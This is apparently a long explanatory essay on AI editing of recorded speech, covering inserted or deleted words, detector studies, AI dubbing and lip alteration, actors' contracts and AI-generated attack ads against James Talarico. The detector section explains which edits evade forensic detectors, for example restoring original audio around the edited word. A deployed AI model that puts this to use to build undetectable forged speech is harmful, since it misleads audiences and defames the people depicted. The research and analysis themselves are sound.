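When an editor removed an "um" with older software, the cut usually left a small jump in the picture, which told attentive viewers that something was missing. Newer tools generate frames to cover the cut. This harms nobody in a training video, but it would matter in an interview where a minister hesitated for four seconds before denying that she had read a report, because viewers might reasonably want to see the hesitation.

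Whether it is acceptable to correct a slip depends on who makes the correction and what the recording is for. Suppose a lecturer says "1989" when she means "1998", and later corrects the date in her online course. She chose the change herself, it expresses what she meant, and her students want to know the right date rather than what she originally said. If a broadcaster made the same correction to a live debate, viewers would wrongly believe that the debater had said the right date. The Supreme Court accepted in *Masson* that a reporter might correct an obvious slip in a printed quotation, but a debate is different because people watch it partly to see who makes mistakes.

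Inserting words that the speaker never said is the riskiest use, and the insertion can be short. Suppose the clinic director told the residents, "I'm confident the grant will come through." Adding "not" after "I'm" reverses the statement, although she said the other seven words. The new word might last a fifth of a second, so more than 99.99 percent of an hour-long recording could still be authentic. Deleting a "not" that she did say would also reverse her meaning.

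### What listeners notice

Few experiments have tested whether people can hear such small edits. In the most direct test, Huang, Kuo and colleagues (*Detecting the Undetectable*, 2025) made two altered versions of each of 20 genuine recordings. For one, they generated a new sentence in the speaker's voice, cut out the word they wanted and pasted it into the original. For the other, they masked the word and had a model fill the gap using the surrounding sound. Seventeen listeners rated how sure they were that each of the 60 clips was real or edited. The listeners found the filled gaps harder to spot than the pasted words, as one would expect, because a pasted word was not generated to fit its surroundings. Seventeen people are too few to estimate how often the public would be fooled.

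Studies of fully synthetic speech are much larger, but their results vary. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an online experiment in which listeners caught about 73 percent of the fakes, and examples given beforehand helped only slightly. A pooled analysis of 56 studies, cited in *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), found that non-experts detected deepfakes with an average accuracy of 55.5 percent, close to guessing. Partial edits are probably even harder to detect, because the genuine words around them give listeners little reason for suspicion.

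People also mistake genuine recordings for fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 participants, listeners identified genuine recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake. Telling the public to be suspicious might therefore lead more people to reject a genuine recording of the director, without helping them find an inserted "not".

### What detectors notice

Automatic detectors can do far better than people if they have been trained on the right kind of edit. Making a detector stricter catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. Researchers usually report a detector's *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the setting where the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives a rate of 50 percent.

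For *PartialEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model change about one word in each of thousands of English sentences, producing lines such as "Please ignore Stella". They then used four speech-editing tools to alter the recordings to match. A detector trained on an older collection of pasted fakes had an error rate of 2.55 percent on that collection and 23.72 percent on the new edits. Retraining it on the new edits reduced its error rate on them to 2.14 percent, but its error rate on the old fakes rose to 23.06 percent. Training on both collections kept the error rate at 3 percent or below on each.

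Many editing tools process the whole recording, which leaves faint traces even in the unchanged words. Zhang, Tian and colleagues removed those traces by putting the original sound back everywhere except at the edited word. This made the forgery harder to detect, raising the old detector's error rate from 12.95 percent to 23.72 percent.

When edits are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag more genuine clips than edited ones. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 clips, of which 10 are edited. At an error rate of 2.14 percent, the detector would probably catch all 10 but would also flag about 21 genuine clips, so about two out of three alarms would be false. At 23.72 percent, it would catch seven or eight of the edited clips and flag about 235 genuine ones.

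The newest large test suggests that the higher figure is more realistic for an unfamiliar tool. For *SPADE*, Tseng, Fursule and colleagues (2026) collected speech in 12 languages edited with five tools. They trained detectors to mark which 160-millisecond slices of a recording were altered. The table shows the equal error rates for English.

| Tool used for training | Edits made with the same tool | Edits made with the other four tools |
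|---|---|---|
| XTTS | 0.3% | 41.5–49.5% |
| VoiceCraft-X | 0.7% | 42.1–44.3% |
| F5-TTS | 2.3% | 40.6–49.6% |
| SSR-Speech | 12.2% | 20.3–43.9% |
| VoiceCraft | 14.8% | 12.1–34.3% |

The three detectors that did best on familiar edits performed close to chance on unfamiliar ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these detectors had learned the quirks of one tool, while the last two had learned to detect unnatural transitions, which many tools produce. Training on four tools and testing on the fifth gave error rates between 14.7 and 37.7 percent. Since developers keep releasing new tools, detectors will often face unfamiliar kinds of edits.

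A change of language usually mattered less. The detector trained on English edits from XTTS had an error rate of 0.6 percent on Spanish edits, but 14.8 percent on Chinese ones. Background noise was a bigger problem. The same detector's error rate on English rose from 0.3 percent to 10.4 percent with moderate noise, and to 21.7 percent when the noise was as loud as the speech. A phone recording of a crowded public meeting could easily have noise in that range.

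The kind of edit also affects how accurately detectors locate it. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, tested two detectors on edits made with tools the detectors had been trained on. The better one had error rates of 2.1 percent for replaced words, 3.3 percent for inserted words and 4.8 percent for deleted words. The other detector's error rate was 10.4 percent for deletions made with SSR-Speech. The study does not establish why deletions are harder to locate, but one likely reason is that they leave only a join in the recording and add no new word that a detector could find.

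Whether an edit reversed the meaning made almost no difference to how well detectors located it. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the second detector scored 93.2 at locating SSR-Speech edits that substituted an opposite, such as "sad" for "happy", and 93.7 for near-synonyms, such as "large" for "big". These detectors analyse sound, not meaning, so somebody still has to decide whether an edit matters.

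Forensic voice comparison is a poor way to detect replaced words. An examiner who compares a disputed recording with known samples of the director's voice may conclude that she is the speaker, because nearly all of the recording is her real speech. *Same Speaker, Not Human* warns that averaging a score over the whole recording can dilute the effect of a short synthetic segment.

### The safeguards proposed in 2019

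Fried and colleagues foresaw that people might use their method to falsify statements and slander public figures. They proposed that any video made with the tool should be clearly identifiable as synthetic from its context (as in a fictional film), a statement in the video or a watermark. They also said that editors should get the performers' permission before showing an altered video to a broad audience. They called for researchers to keep improving the detection of manipulated video and for a public debate that would lead to suitable laws.

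Fried and colleagues wanted editors to pass both of the first two proposed tests, disclosure and consent. That is sensible because a speaker can consent to an edit that misleads her audience, and telling the audience about an edit would not make it fair to change her words against her will.

The third proposal looks weaker than it did in 2019, given how badly detectors handle unfamiliar tools. Watermarks avoid some of that difficulty because a program can look for a known signal instead of unknown traces of editing. SSR-Speech embeds a watermark in the part of the recording it edits. But Tseng and colleagues found no evidence that their detectors could use it, so checking for a watermark probably requires software designed to read it. A forger can also choose a tool that adds no watermark.

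Viewers who saw only the caption "audio edited" would not know whether somebody had removed a cough or added the word "not". They could judge the change for themselves if the caption included the speaker's original sentence or a link to the unedited recording.

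## AI dubbing and replaced film dialogue

The exact wording test doesn't work for dubs, or for any other translation. Viewers can tell that an ordinary dub is a translation because the voice belongs to someone else and the lips don't match the words. AI dubbing can reproduce the speaker's own voice and alter their lip movements to match, which makes the dub more pleasant to watch but its mistakes harder to notice.

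### From a recording to a translated script

*Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) traces the usual procedure to a 2020 paper by Amazon researchers. Software transcribes the speech, translates the transcript, generates speech of about the right length in the new language, and mixes it with the original background sound. Some tools then alter the picture so the speaker's mouth fits the new words.

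A mistake in the transcript carries through to the finished dub. If the clinic director tells a noisy hall "We can keep the clinic open" and the software transcribes "can" as "can't", even a perfect translation of the transcript will mean the opposite of what she said. Google's *Use automatic dubbing*, the help page for YouTube's dubbing feature, warns creators that accents, dialects and background noise cause errors, and a public meeting may well have all three.

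A transcript also leaves out tone. "Wonderful news about the grant" may be sincere or bitter, and a translator who sees only the text has to guess. *X-Dubbing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces this problem by giving the translating model the audio, including its rhythm and intonation.

Translation can introduce further errors, and Google admits to trouble with proper nouns, idioms and jargon. The Japanese public broadcaster NHK relied on Google Translate for its AI subtitles. In February 2025 the system mishandled the name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands, and NHK had to discontinue the service, according to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026). Subtitles leave the original speech audible, so anyone who knows a little Japanese can hear "Senkaku".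 If a dub in a newsreader's cloned voice used the Chinese name, the newsreader would seem to have taken China's side.

The same blog post recounts an older case from 2017, when a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting that meant "Good morning". Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours, reportedly without asking any Arabic-speaking officer to read the original. Facebook apologised.

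Most errors are less dramatic. A translation model may drop hedges, as the paraphrasing models described earlier did, and a viewer who doesn't speak the original language couldn't tell.

### Making the line fit the shot

A dubbed sentence has to take about as long as the original, or the voice will continue after the mouth has closed. Choi and colleagues estimate how long a translation will take to speak by counting syllables:

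D_t = D_s · (N_t / r_t) / (N_s / r_s)

D_s is the length of the original speech in seconds, and D_t is the estimated length of the translation. N_s and N_t are the numbers of syllables in the original and the translation, and r_s and r_t are the average speaking rates of the two languages in syllables per second.

Suppose the director takes two seconds to say "We may have to close the clinic if the grant fails", which has 12 syllables. A careful Spanish translation has 19. If English averages 6 syllables a second and Spanish 7.5, the director is speaking at an average pace, and the translation at an average Spanish pace would take 19/7.5, or about 2.5 seconds. The dub is half a second too long for the shot, and the translator can fix this in several ways.

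| Spanish line | In English | Syllables | Time | What the audience loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quizá tengamos que cerrar la clínica si falla la subvención" | We may have to close the clinic if the grant fails | 19 | 2.5 s | Nothing, but the line is too long |
| The same line, sped up | The same | 19 | 2.0 s | Her calm delivery |
| "Tendremos que cerrar si falla la subvención" | We will have to close if the grant fails | 13 | 1.7 s | The hedge |
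| "Quizá tengamos que cerrar la clínica" | We may have to close the clinic | 12 | 1.6 s | The condition |
| "Sin la subvención, quizá haya que cerrar" | Without the grant, it may be necessary to close | 12 | 1.6 s | The words "we" and "the clinic" |

Speeding up the full translation to 9.5 syllables a second, about a quarter faster than normal, could make a composed woman sound panicked. The last line is by far the best because it keeps the hedge and the condition, and viewers who have been watching a meeting about a clinic will know what might close. But it takes as long to say as the line that omits the condition, so software that checks only the length would accept either.

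Human dubbers seem to handle this pressure well. *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) compared English-language Amazon series with their professional Spanish and German dubs. On average, the original and dubbed speech overlapped for only 66 percent of the time that either actor was speaking, so the dubbers often let a line start early or finish late. They also varied their speaking rate less than the original actors. Lines spoken with the mouth in view scored about as well for translation quality as lines spoken off screen, where the dubbers had more freedom.

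The last result is reassuring but not conclusive. Brannon and colleagues used automatic quality scores, which may not detect the loss of a word like "maybe", and they cite an earlier study of a much smaller collection that did find worse translations for on-screen dialogue. They also mention a textbook example of acceptable licence, in which a dubber changes an omelette to a pie because the word fits the actor's lips better. That change is harmless in a sitcom if the omelette isn't shown, but a documentary about a poisoning would need to name the correct food.

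Timing has been harder to automate. In *HOMURA*, a January 2026 study of Chinese-to-English translation, standard models produced English that was too long to speak naturally in the time available. The study puts the comfortable limit for English listeners at 6 syllables a second. A model trained to stay within that kind of limit kept 86.7 percent of its lines below it, 3.7 percentage points more than the best competing system, but the remaining lines would still sound rushed.

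Relying on the synthetic voice alone to match the original timing doesn't work well either. Languages carry different amounts of information per syllable, and *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the voice would have to vary its speed widely from word to word. A translation can also be too short. *Improving Isochronous Machine Translation with Target Factors and Auxiliary Counters* (2023) describes models that often repeated a word at the end of a segment, probably because they had finished the translation but still had time to fill. A viewer might hear the repetition as a stammer or as emphasis.

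Choi and colleagues try to resolve these conflicts by training the translation model on scores of its spoken translations. Their software generates several translations of a line, converts each to speech, and scores them for speaking rate, translation quality and fit with the lips. It ranks one version above another only if that version is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Training therefore never favors a version with better lip sync but a lower quality score. But if the quality score doesn't reflect a condition missing from the translation, this method won't correct the omission.

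### Keeping the voice and changing the lips

The system then has to speak the translation with the right delivery, often in a clone of the speaker's voice. Early YouTube dubs used stock voices that conveyed none of the original emotion. Newer ones copy pitch and intonation in some languages, but translation changes the word order, so the emphasis has to move too. If the director stresses "may", the second word of her sentence, the Spanish voice should stress "quizá", the first word of the translation. Brannon and colleagues found that human dubbing actors do something like this. The pitch and loudness of a dubbed word matched those of the corresponding English word better than those of its neighbours.

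Companies that sell dubbing software think automatic dubbing still needs human direction. In Streaming Media's *Optimising Dubbing for Streaming Dialogue and Singing in the AI Era*, Anton Dvorkovich of the dubbing company Dubformer says there are thousands of correct ways to say a line and that each director would choose differently. His company is building tools that let a person make the voice more energetic or change which word it stresses. A film studio can pay someone to do that for every line, but someone who uploads a video every week probably can't.

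A voice clone also makes the speaker seem fluent in a language she may not know. Schwartz warns Instagram users in *Meta's AI translation remakes Reels in your language* that the Indian and Latin American creators who suddenly speak fluent English may have had help from AI. The false impression rarely matters in a cookery video, but it matters more when a politician appears to address immigrants in their own language, because some of them will think he made the effort to learn it.

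Viewers can normally tell that a film is dubbed by watching the actors' mouths. In the dubs that Brannon and colleagues studied, the sound matched the shape of the original actor's lips for only about 12 percent of on-screen speaking time, though small timing errors in the measurement make this an underestimate. Audiences get used to the mismatch, and some unconsciously stop looking at the mouth, but they can still see the mismatch if they look.

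Altering the lips removes this sign and much of the pressure on the translator. In *Improving Video Voice Dubbing Through Deep Learning*, a Google blog post, McCartney, Kwatra and colleagues (2022) explain that fitting dialogue to existing lip movements can make the translation slightly less accurate. Their software changed the mouth instead, so the speakers appeared to have used the new language from the start. With such a tool, the director's full Spanish sentence could run half a second into the silence after her English one. It still couldn't run past the end of the shot, or over a resident who interrupted her, unless the editor also generated extra footage.

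Lip alteration can therefore make a dub more faithful to the speaker's meaning while hiding that it is a dub. Choi and colleagues leave the video unchanged, partly because new lip movements may not match the original gestures and head movements, and partly because a service that alters lips needs a separate video for every language instead of a separate soundtrack.

### What YouTube and Meta do

YouTube made automatic dubbing available to all creators in February 2026. The company reported in *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* that more than 6 million people a day had watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December. Meta launched its version in August 2025 for Reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram. The two services differ most in who decides to dub a video.

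| | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the dub | On by default for eligible channels | The creator opts in |
| Voice | Synthetic; copies the speaker's pitch and intonation in some languages | Clone of the creator's voice |
| Lips | Experimental, for selected channels | Optional |
| Creator's review | Optional; can read the transcript, publish or delete, but not edit the dub | Can preview the dub before publishing |
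| Label | "auto-dubbed" in the video description | "Translated with Meta AI" on the Reel |
| Viewer's choice | Can switch to the original soundtrack | Can select "Don't translate" |

YouTube also refuses to dub speech so fast that the result would be "unlistenable". Google's help page lists the kinds of errors to expect but not how often they occur, and YouTube's audience figures measure the dubs' popularity rather than their accuracy, so a creator has to check the quality of a Hindi dub herself.

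Creators have trouble checking an AI dub before they approve it, because most people who need a Hindi dub can't read Hindi. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Dubbing Rollout Ties Into Long-Term AI Language Push* (2025) describes the preview that Meta offers creators, but a creator who doesn't know the language can judge little more than the lip sync. She can't check YouTube's transcript either, so when she approves a dub, she consents to a statement she can't understand.

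A quick way to check a translated transcript is to translate it back into the original language. The Professional Interpreter describes how a Kansas police officer used Google Translate in 2017 to ask a Spanish-speaking driver, "Can I search the car?" The software produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Google Translate turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car?" The driver had said yes, and the officer found drugs, but a federal court threw out the evidence because the driver had not clearly consented to a search. Back-translation might catch a missing "not" or "if", but it can also hide an error if the second translation reverses it, so a speaker with something at stake still needs someone who knows both languages.

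Meta and YouTube both tell viewers that a video is dubbed, but not very prominently. 9to5Mac (2025) called Meta's label a "subtle indicator", and YouTube puts its label in the description below the video. YouTube also chooses each viewer's language from their watch history unless they set a preference, so some viewers will hear a dub they didn't ask for and never read the label. YouTube lets viewers switch to the original soundtrack, which is more useful than either label because a bilingual viewer can compare the original with the dub.

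Neither label shows whether everyone in the video agreed to the change. In 2022, McCartney and colleagues used voice cloning and lip alteration only when both the content's owner and the speakers consented. On YouTube, the channel controls the dubbing settings. If the clinic director gives an interview to a local channel that leaves the default automatic dubbing on, the host can turn off the Spanish dub, but she can't.

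### *Watch the Skies*

The Swedish science-fiction film *UFO Sweden* (2022) reached American cinemas in May 2025 as *Watch the Skies*. Its actors re-recorded their dialogue in English, and the company Flawless then used its TrueSync software to alter their faces to match. According to Paste, the aim was to make the film look as though the Swedish cast and crew had shot it in English. According to promotional material reprinted by Slice of SciFi (2025), the process is called "vubbing", short for visual dubbing, and used no synthetic audio.

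The viewer therefore hears the actors' own performances but sees mouths that software has partly redrawn. mxdwn reports that the only other change to the film is a new prologue, and that the actors speak English with Swedish accents. The accents suit the story, which is still set in Sweden.

Critics disagreed about the result. In *Watch The Skies Review* (2025), the Mama's Geeky reviewer enjoyed the film but found the altered lips "extremely distracting" and kept staring at people's mouths. In *Watch the Skies*, the Reeling Reviews critic called the technology "undeniably slick" and thought it would make genre films easier for many people to watch, but would not want it used on art-house films or well-known actors. *A New Way to Watch Foreign Language Films* (2025), a blog post by a viewer who had seen only the trailer, described the lip sync as convincing and some of the faces as uncanny.

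The film appears to have deceived no one. The cast took part in the change, the advertising promoted it, and viewers know that the Swedish teenager speaking the lines is fictional in either language. The critics' complaints are about acting and taste. An actor who opposed the change would have had a more serious complaint, and American actors took up that issue with the studios.

### What the actors' contract requires

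SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The agreement that followed, the *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), requires a producer to get an actor's consent before digitally altering a performance the actor has already recorded. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately, and it must describe the alteration in reasonably specific terms.

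The producer doesn't need consent if the picture or soundtrack remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". This exception lets an editor fix a fluffed line or remove a cough without asking the actor. Because of the "or", it may also cover an altered line that matches the script but not the performance. Suppose an actor playing a clinic director finds the scripted "We will have to close" too blunt and says "We may have to close" on set. A producer who later changed "may" to "will" could argue that the line was now as scripted.

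Another paragraph of the contract lists changes that never need consent. These include noise reduction, changes of timing or pitch, "an adjustment in dialogue", and adjusting an actor's lips, face, body movement or voice to a foreign language. A studio may also change dialogue to sell a film in a particular market. The contract's examples are replacing talk of a plane crash in the version shown on flights and altering dialogue to suit a country's cultural norms. Under these terms, a studio could use software to make an American star speak French in his own voice for a French release without asking him.

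The union and the studios revised the rule in 2026. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes two changes that matter here:

- A producer will need the actor's consent to use a *digital replica*, a computer-made copy of the actor's voice or likeness, to dub a performance into another language. The rule covers films and series that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.
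- "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the actor received on or before the last day of performing the scene. A producer can't rewrite the script afterwards and then claim that an altered performance matches it.

Union members ratified the agreement with 91.4 percent in favour, Screen Daily reported. In the example above, the producer could still restore "will", because the actor had the script. But if "will" first appeared in a draft written after the shoot, the producer could no longer use that draft to justify adding it. Because the dubbing rule takes effect late, a film now in production can still be released abroad with a cloned voice that its star never approved.

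The summary also leaves unclear how the contract treats films like *Watch the Skies*. It refers to dubbing with a digital replica, which may or may not include redrawing only the lips while a person, either the original actor or someone else, supplies the voice. The answer will depend on the full contract, and perhaps on an arbitrator.

The contract's consent requirement gives actors limited protection. In answers to members' questions about the 2023 deal, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a digital replica. A star can bargain over that, but an actor with a small part is more likely to sign. The remedy for a violation is money, so an actor can't use the clause to stop a film's release.

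Payment is another way to protect performers. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) describes the union's contract for animated television, under which voice actors whose performances are digitally altered into a foreign language become eligible for *residuals* (payments for reuse of a programme) based on the foreign version's distribution.

All of these rules protect actors and give the audience no direct protection. "Substantially as scripted" resembles the material-change test, but it compares the altered film with a script that viewers never see. That is reasonable for fiction, because viewers have no right to the lines as first written.

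### Actors and witnesses

The best argument for AI dubbing is that it lets people follow videos in languages they don't speak. McCartney and colleagues noted that a large share of YouTube videos are in English, which fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak as a first or second language. Subtitles are little help to viewers who can't see them or who read slowly. A studio dub costs far too much for most online videos, so without AI dubbing they usually wouldn't be translated at all.

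A clone also preserves the performer's voice, which a conventional dub replaces. Li (2025), in *How AI can make foreign language films more immersive*, argues that ordinary dubbing often loses the emotional nuance of a performance. Li's team altered the actors' faces in the Polish film *The Champion* and reports that English-speaking audiences were more satisfied with the new version. The team designed its process partly to avoid having to change the script, an advantage lip alteration would also give the clinic director's translator.

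Dubbing actors have the most to lose from synthetic voices. *A New Way to Watch Foreign Language Films* describes strong resistance to these voices because they displace human ones. Its writer sympathises where the dubbing is good, as in Germany, where studios take great care over casting and timing, but has "no qualms" about replacing bad dubs with better synthetic ones. That is a fair position for a viewer, although a bad dub may result from a hurried script or schedule, which a synthetic voice wouldn't fix. A good dubbing actor also does part of the translating, for example by noticing that a line is sarcastic. Many of Dvorkovich's thousands of correct readings would be wrong for the scene.

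A separate objection, unrelated to jobs, is that in a documentary the original voice is part of the testimony. Suppose a former prisoner is asked who informed on her, and she waits three seconds, lowers her voice and gives a name. Her pause, like the minister's hesitation in the previous section, helps viewers judge the answer. The dubbing system determines how much of that pause remains. If the translation runs long and the altered lips keep moving through the pause, she will seem to answer at once, and viewers will lose that evidence even if the translation is flawless.

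An actor's consent resolves more of the ethical concerns about altered dialogue than an interviewee's does. Actors speak lines that somebody else wrote, and viewers don't treat those lines as the actor's own claims. If an actor agrees to the change and the studio pays her properly, the change usually wrongs nobody. But an interviewee speaks as herself, and viewers, historians and perhaps courts will rely on what she appears to have said. Even if she agrees to have her voice cloned, a mistranslation would still misrepresent what she said.

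*The Champion* tells a true story, but its AI dubbing alters an actor's performance. Viewers know that an actor is playing Pietrzykowski, so his altered lip movements are not evidence about Auschwitz. Using the same software on a filmed interview with a survivor would change a historical record, even if it was well intended and helped English-speaking schoolchildren follow her.

Documentary makers can translate speech aloud and still keep the original voice. They have long done this by letting the speaker begin in her own language, lowering the volume after a few words, and having a translator read over her. Viewers who can't read subtitles get the meaning, and everyone can hear that there is a translation and roughly how she sounded. A film-maker who prefers a clone of her voice could use it the same way, keeping the original audible underneath and leaving her lip movements unaltered.

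## Written posts turned into filmed speech: the Talarico campaign videos

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, released a video that showed James Talarico saying aloud what he had only typed, whereas a dub starts from something the speaker said aloud. Talarico, a Texas state legislator training to be a Presbyterian minister, had won the Democratic nomination for the Senate about a week earlier. Republicans also edited his words in other ways during the campaign, one of which needed no AI.

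| Edit | What was real | What the editors changed |
|---|---|---|
| Border clip, January and May | Words, voice and picture | Cut the second half of a sentence |
| Posts read aloud, March | The words of his posts | Invented the voice, face and setting; dropped the surrounding posts |
| Asides between the posts, March | Nothing | Invented the words as well |
| "King James" ad, September | Some phrases | Joined and reworded remarks; invented the voice, face and scene |

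### The lock on the door

In a primary debate on 24 January, Talarico compared the southern border to a front porch. He said it should have "a giant welcome mat out front" and "a lock on the door". He added that the country could welcome immigrants and still keep out people who meant harm. Republicans circulated a clip that stopped at "out front". The next day his spokesman, JT Ennis, posted the full sentence and accused the NRSC of cutting it. The Daily Wire reprinted his message.

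Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, won the Republican nomination in May and used the shortened quotation in an ad a day later. Text on the screen read, "'A welcome mat,' not a border wall." Only the first three words are Talarico's, but a viewer could easily attribute the whole line to him. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, rated the ad's claim that Talarico wanted a wide-open border "Mostly False".

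Cutting the mention of the lock changes Talarico's meaning, just as cutting "if the grant fails" changed the clinic director's. Talarico complained to Fox News that the clip "just sounds like I want open borders". A libel court would probably compare the clip with his whole answer, as the judges did in *Price v. Stossel*, and Paxton's campaign would have trouble claiming an innocent mistake four months after Ennis's correction. But a libel suit is too slow to be much use to a candidate with an election in November. The Supreme Court ruled on Masson's quotations more than seven years after *The New Yorker* printed them.

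### A reading of real posts

In the NRSC's 85-second film, a lifelike synthetic Talarico in a blazer and open-collared shirt reads from Talarico's old social media posts. A narrator calls this a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end. The synthetic Talarico speaks about 170 words in the NRSC's transcript, and roughly 140 of them come from the posts.

In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale quotes a person familiar with the committee's thinking, who said the words were Talarico's own and that the committee had merely used a modern tool to "visualize them for voters".

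There are good arguments for turning the posts into filmed speech. Talarico wrote them in the first person, published them under his own name and presumably wanted people to read them, so the film exposed nothing private. Voters choosing a senator have an interest in what he wrote, and many will watch a short video but never scroll through five years of posts. Attack ads have long used narrators with ominous voices to read an opponent's words. Few people call that forgery, although the narrator's tone isn't the opponent's, just as the synthetic Talarico's tone isn't his. The film also preserved the meaning of Talarico's posts far better than Paxton's ad preserved the meaning of his answer about the border, even though the ad used his real voice.

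Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that even if the posts are real, "seeing the candidate read them lands differently" and can reasonably count as deceptive. The first post in the film, which Talarico wrote in 2021, is an example: "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." According to The Texas Tribune, he was commenting on three mass shootings that had targeted Black, Latino and Asian Americans. His next post linked to an article about a government report from Donald Trump's first term that had found white supremacist extremists to be the deadliest domestic terror threat.

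In the film, Talarico says the sentence in front of a Texas flag while "beaming" (Reuters, 2026). His opponents chose the smile, which makes him seem either callous about mass murder or delighted to have somebody to blame. The post supports neither reading. Viewers are likely to blame Talarico for the smile, whereas they would have blamed the actor or the ad if an actor had played him.

The film also breaks up Talarico's argument. In the same thread, he wrote that as a white man he was "susceptible to the same radicalization" and was lucky to have learned better as a child. The film puts two posts about transgender people between this passage and the one about terrorism, and leaves out any mention of the shootings. Talarico was explaining how boys like him might become killers, but a viewer would probably think he was only apologising for being white.

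Talarico did write the words, as the NRSC says, but Farid is also right that the film conveys more than the words do. The committee could have made an honest version by showing each post on screen, with its date, while an announcer read it. It might not have needed an announcer for the claim that "God is non-binary", since Talarico had said much the same in a speech on the Texas House floor.

The NRSC had used the technique before. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) mentions the committee's video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, from the government shutdown of late 2025. Schumer had told a Punchbowl News reporter that "every day gets better for us", meaning the Democrats' position in the dispute. He had spoken the line aloud, unlike Talarico, whose words came from written posts. In the video, a synthetic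 Schumer repeated it with a grin, as though he were enjoying the shutdown itself.

### Thirty invented words

Between posts, the synthetic Talarico praises them with remarks such as "So true, so true", "Oh I love this one too!" and "Should have been a preacher". He makes three other similar remarks. Dale quotes one of those as "oh, this one is so touching", but the committee's transcript omits "so". Dale found no evidence that Talarico had said any of these things. The person who defended the film as Talarico's real words had no comment on the added remarks.

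The asides make up only about a sixth of his apparent speech, but they change what he seems to think of the posts now. After the primary, the real Talarico told *The New York Times* that he stood by the principles in his old posts but "probably would have said them differently", The Texas Tribune reported. A voter who saw the film would think he had reread the posts in 2026 and been thrilled with them.

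A printed ad would have put quotation marks around the posts and left the mocking asides outside them. In the film, the same face and voice deliver both, so a viewer can't tell where a post ends and an aside begins. The committee could plausibly reply that "Should have been a preacher" is obviously a joke, but that defense is much less plausible for "So true", which a man who believed the post might say.

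The film carried the label "AI GENERATED" in small text in the bottom right corner, above the committee's logo. The label appeared near the start and, after about three seconds, became smaller and fainter. It stayed that way for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico spoke, then returned to its darker, slightly larger form for the last five seconds.

Farid, who studies faked images professionally, missed the label when he first watched. Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* calls it "all but invisible". Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more encouraged, and told Dale that campaigns seemed to be moving from covert to open use of synthetic media.

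A bigger label would have helped only partly, because viewers cannot tell from "AI GENERATED" which words the computer or the committee made up. A viewer who noticed it might be unfair to the NRSC by deciding that Talarico never wrote the posts, or to Talarico by deciding that only the picture was artificial.

### "Just not right after each other"

Paxton's campaign went further in September with an ad called "King James", in which a synthetic Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and recites a creation story. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) prints most of the script. The originals below come from The Texas Tribune and The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake*.

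| In the ad | What Talarico had said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary", by which he later said he meant that God is beyond gender | A provocative remark becomes rewritten scripture |
| "And God said, 'Let there be six genders'" | Modern science recognises more than two "biological sexes — in fact, there are six" | "Sexes" become "genders"; a claim about biology becomes an act of God |
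| "a Christian who hates Christianity" | The same phrase | His explanation is missing: he kept returning to the faith because of Jesus's teachings |

The middle row contains the most serious change. In 2021 Talarico was questioning the sponsor of a bill that would sort school athletes by the sex on their birth certificates. He asked what would happen to intersex children, who are born without typical sex traits, and then listed variations in chromosomes. People may dispute his count, but he was counting biological categories. The ad turned this into a belief about gender, a different and more divisive subject.

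Pat Gray, a BlazeTV host who supports the ad, said that Talarico had "said all of those things" but "Just not right after each other." Gray thus concedes that the ad ran separate statements together, the fault that embarrassed the BBC over its *Panorama* splice. His claim that Talarico said all of them is wrong about "six genders", at least going by the wording the Tribune reports. Blaze Media describes the speech both as Talarico's "own words" and as a "fictional monologue". *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) more fairly describes the ad as using real remarks but altering some of the wording.

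The less faithful ad may be less deceptive about whether the filmed scene really happened. Viewers could believe that Talarico had sat down in March and read his posts to a camera, but few would think he had filmed himself rewriting Genesis in crayon. But viewers can't tell from the crayon scene that the ad changed "sexes" to "genders". A voter can laugh at the scene and still come away believing that Talarico thinks there are six genders, especially as prominent Republicans had been making that claim about him since the spring.

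### Texas's thirty-day ban

In 2019, Texas passed one of the country's strictest laws on political deepfakes. The law makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail, to create a deepfake video and have it published or distributed within 30 days of an election. Prosecutors must show that the creator intended both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

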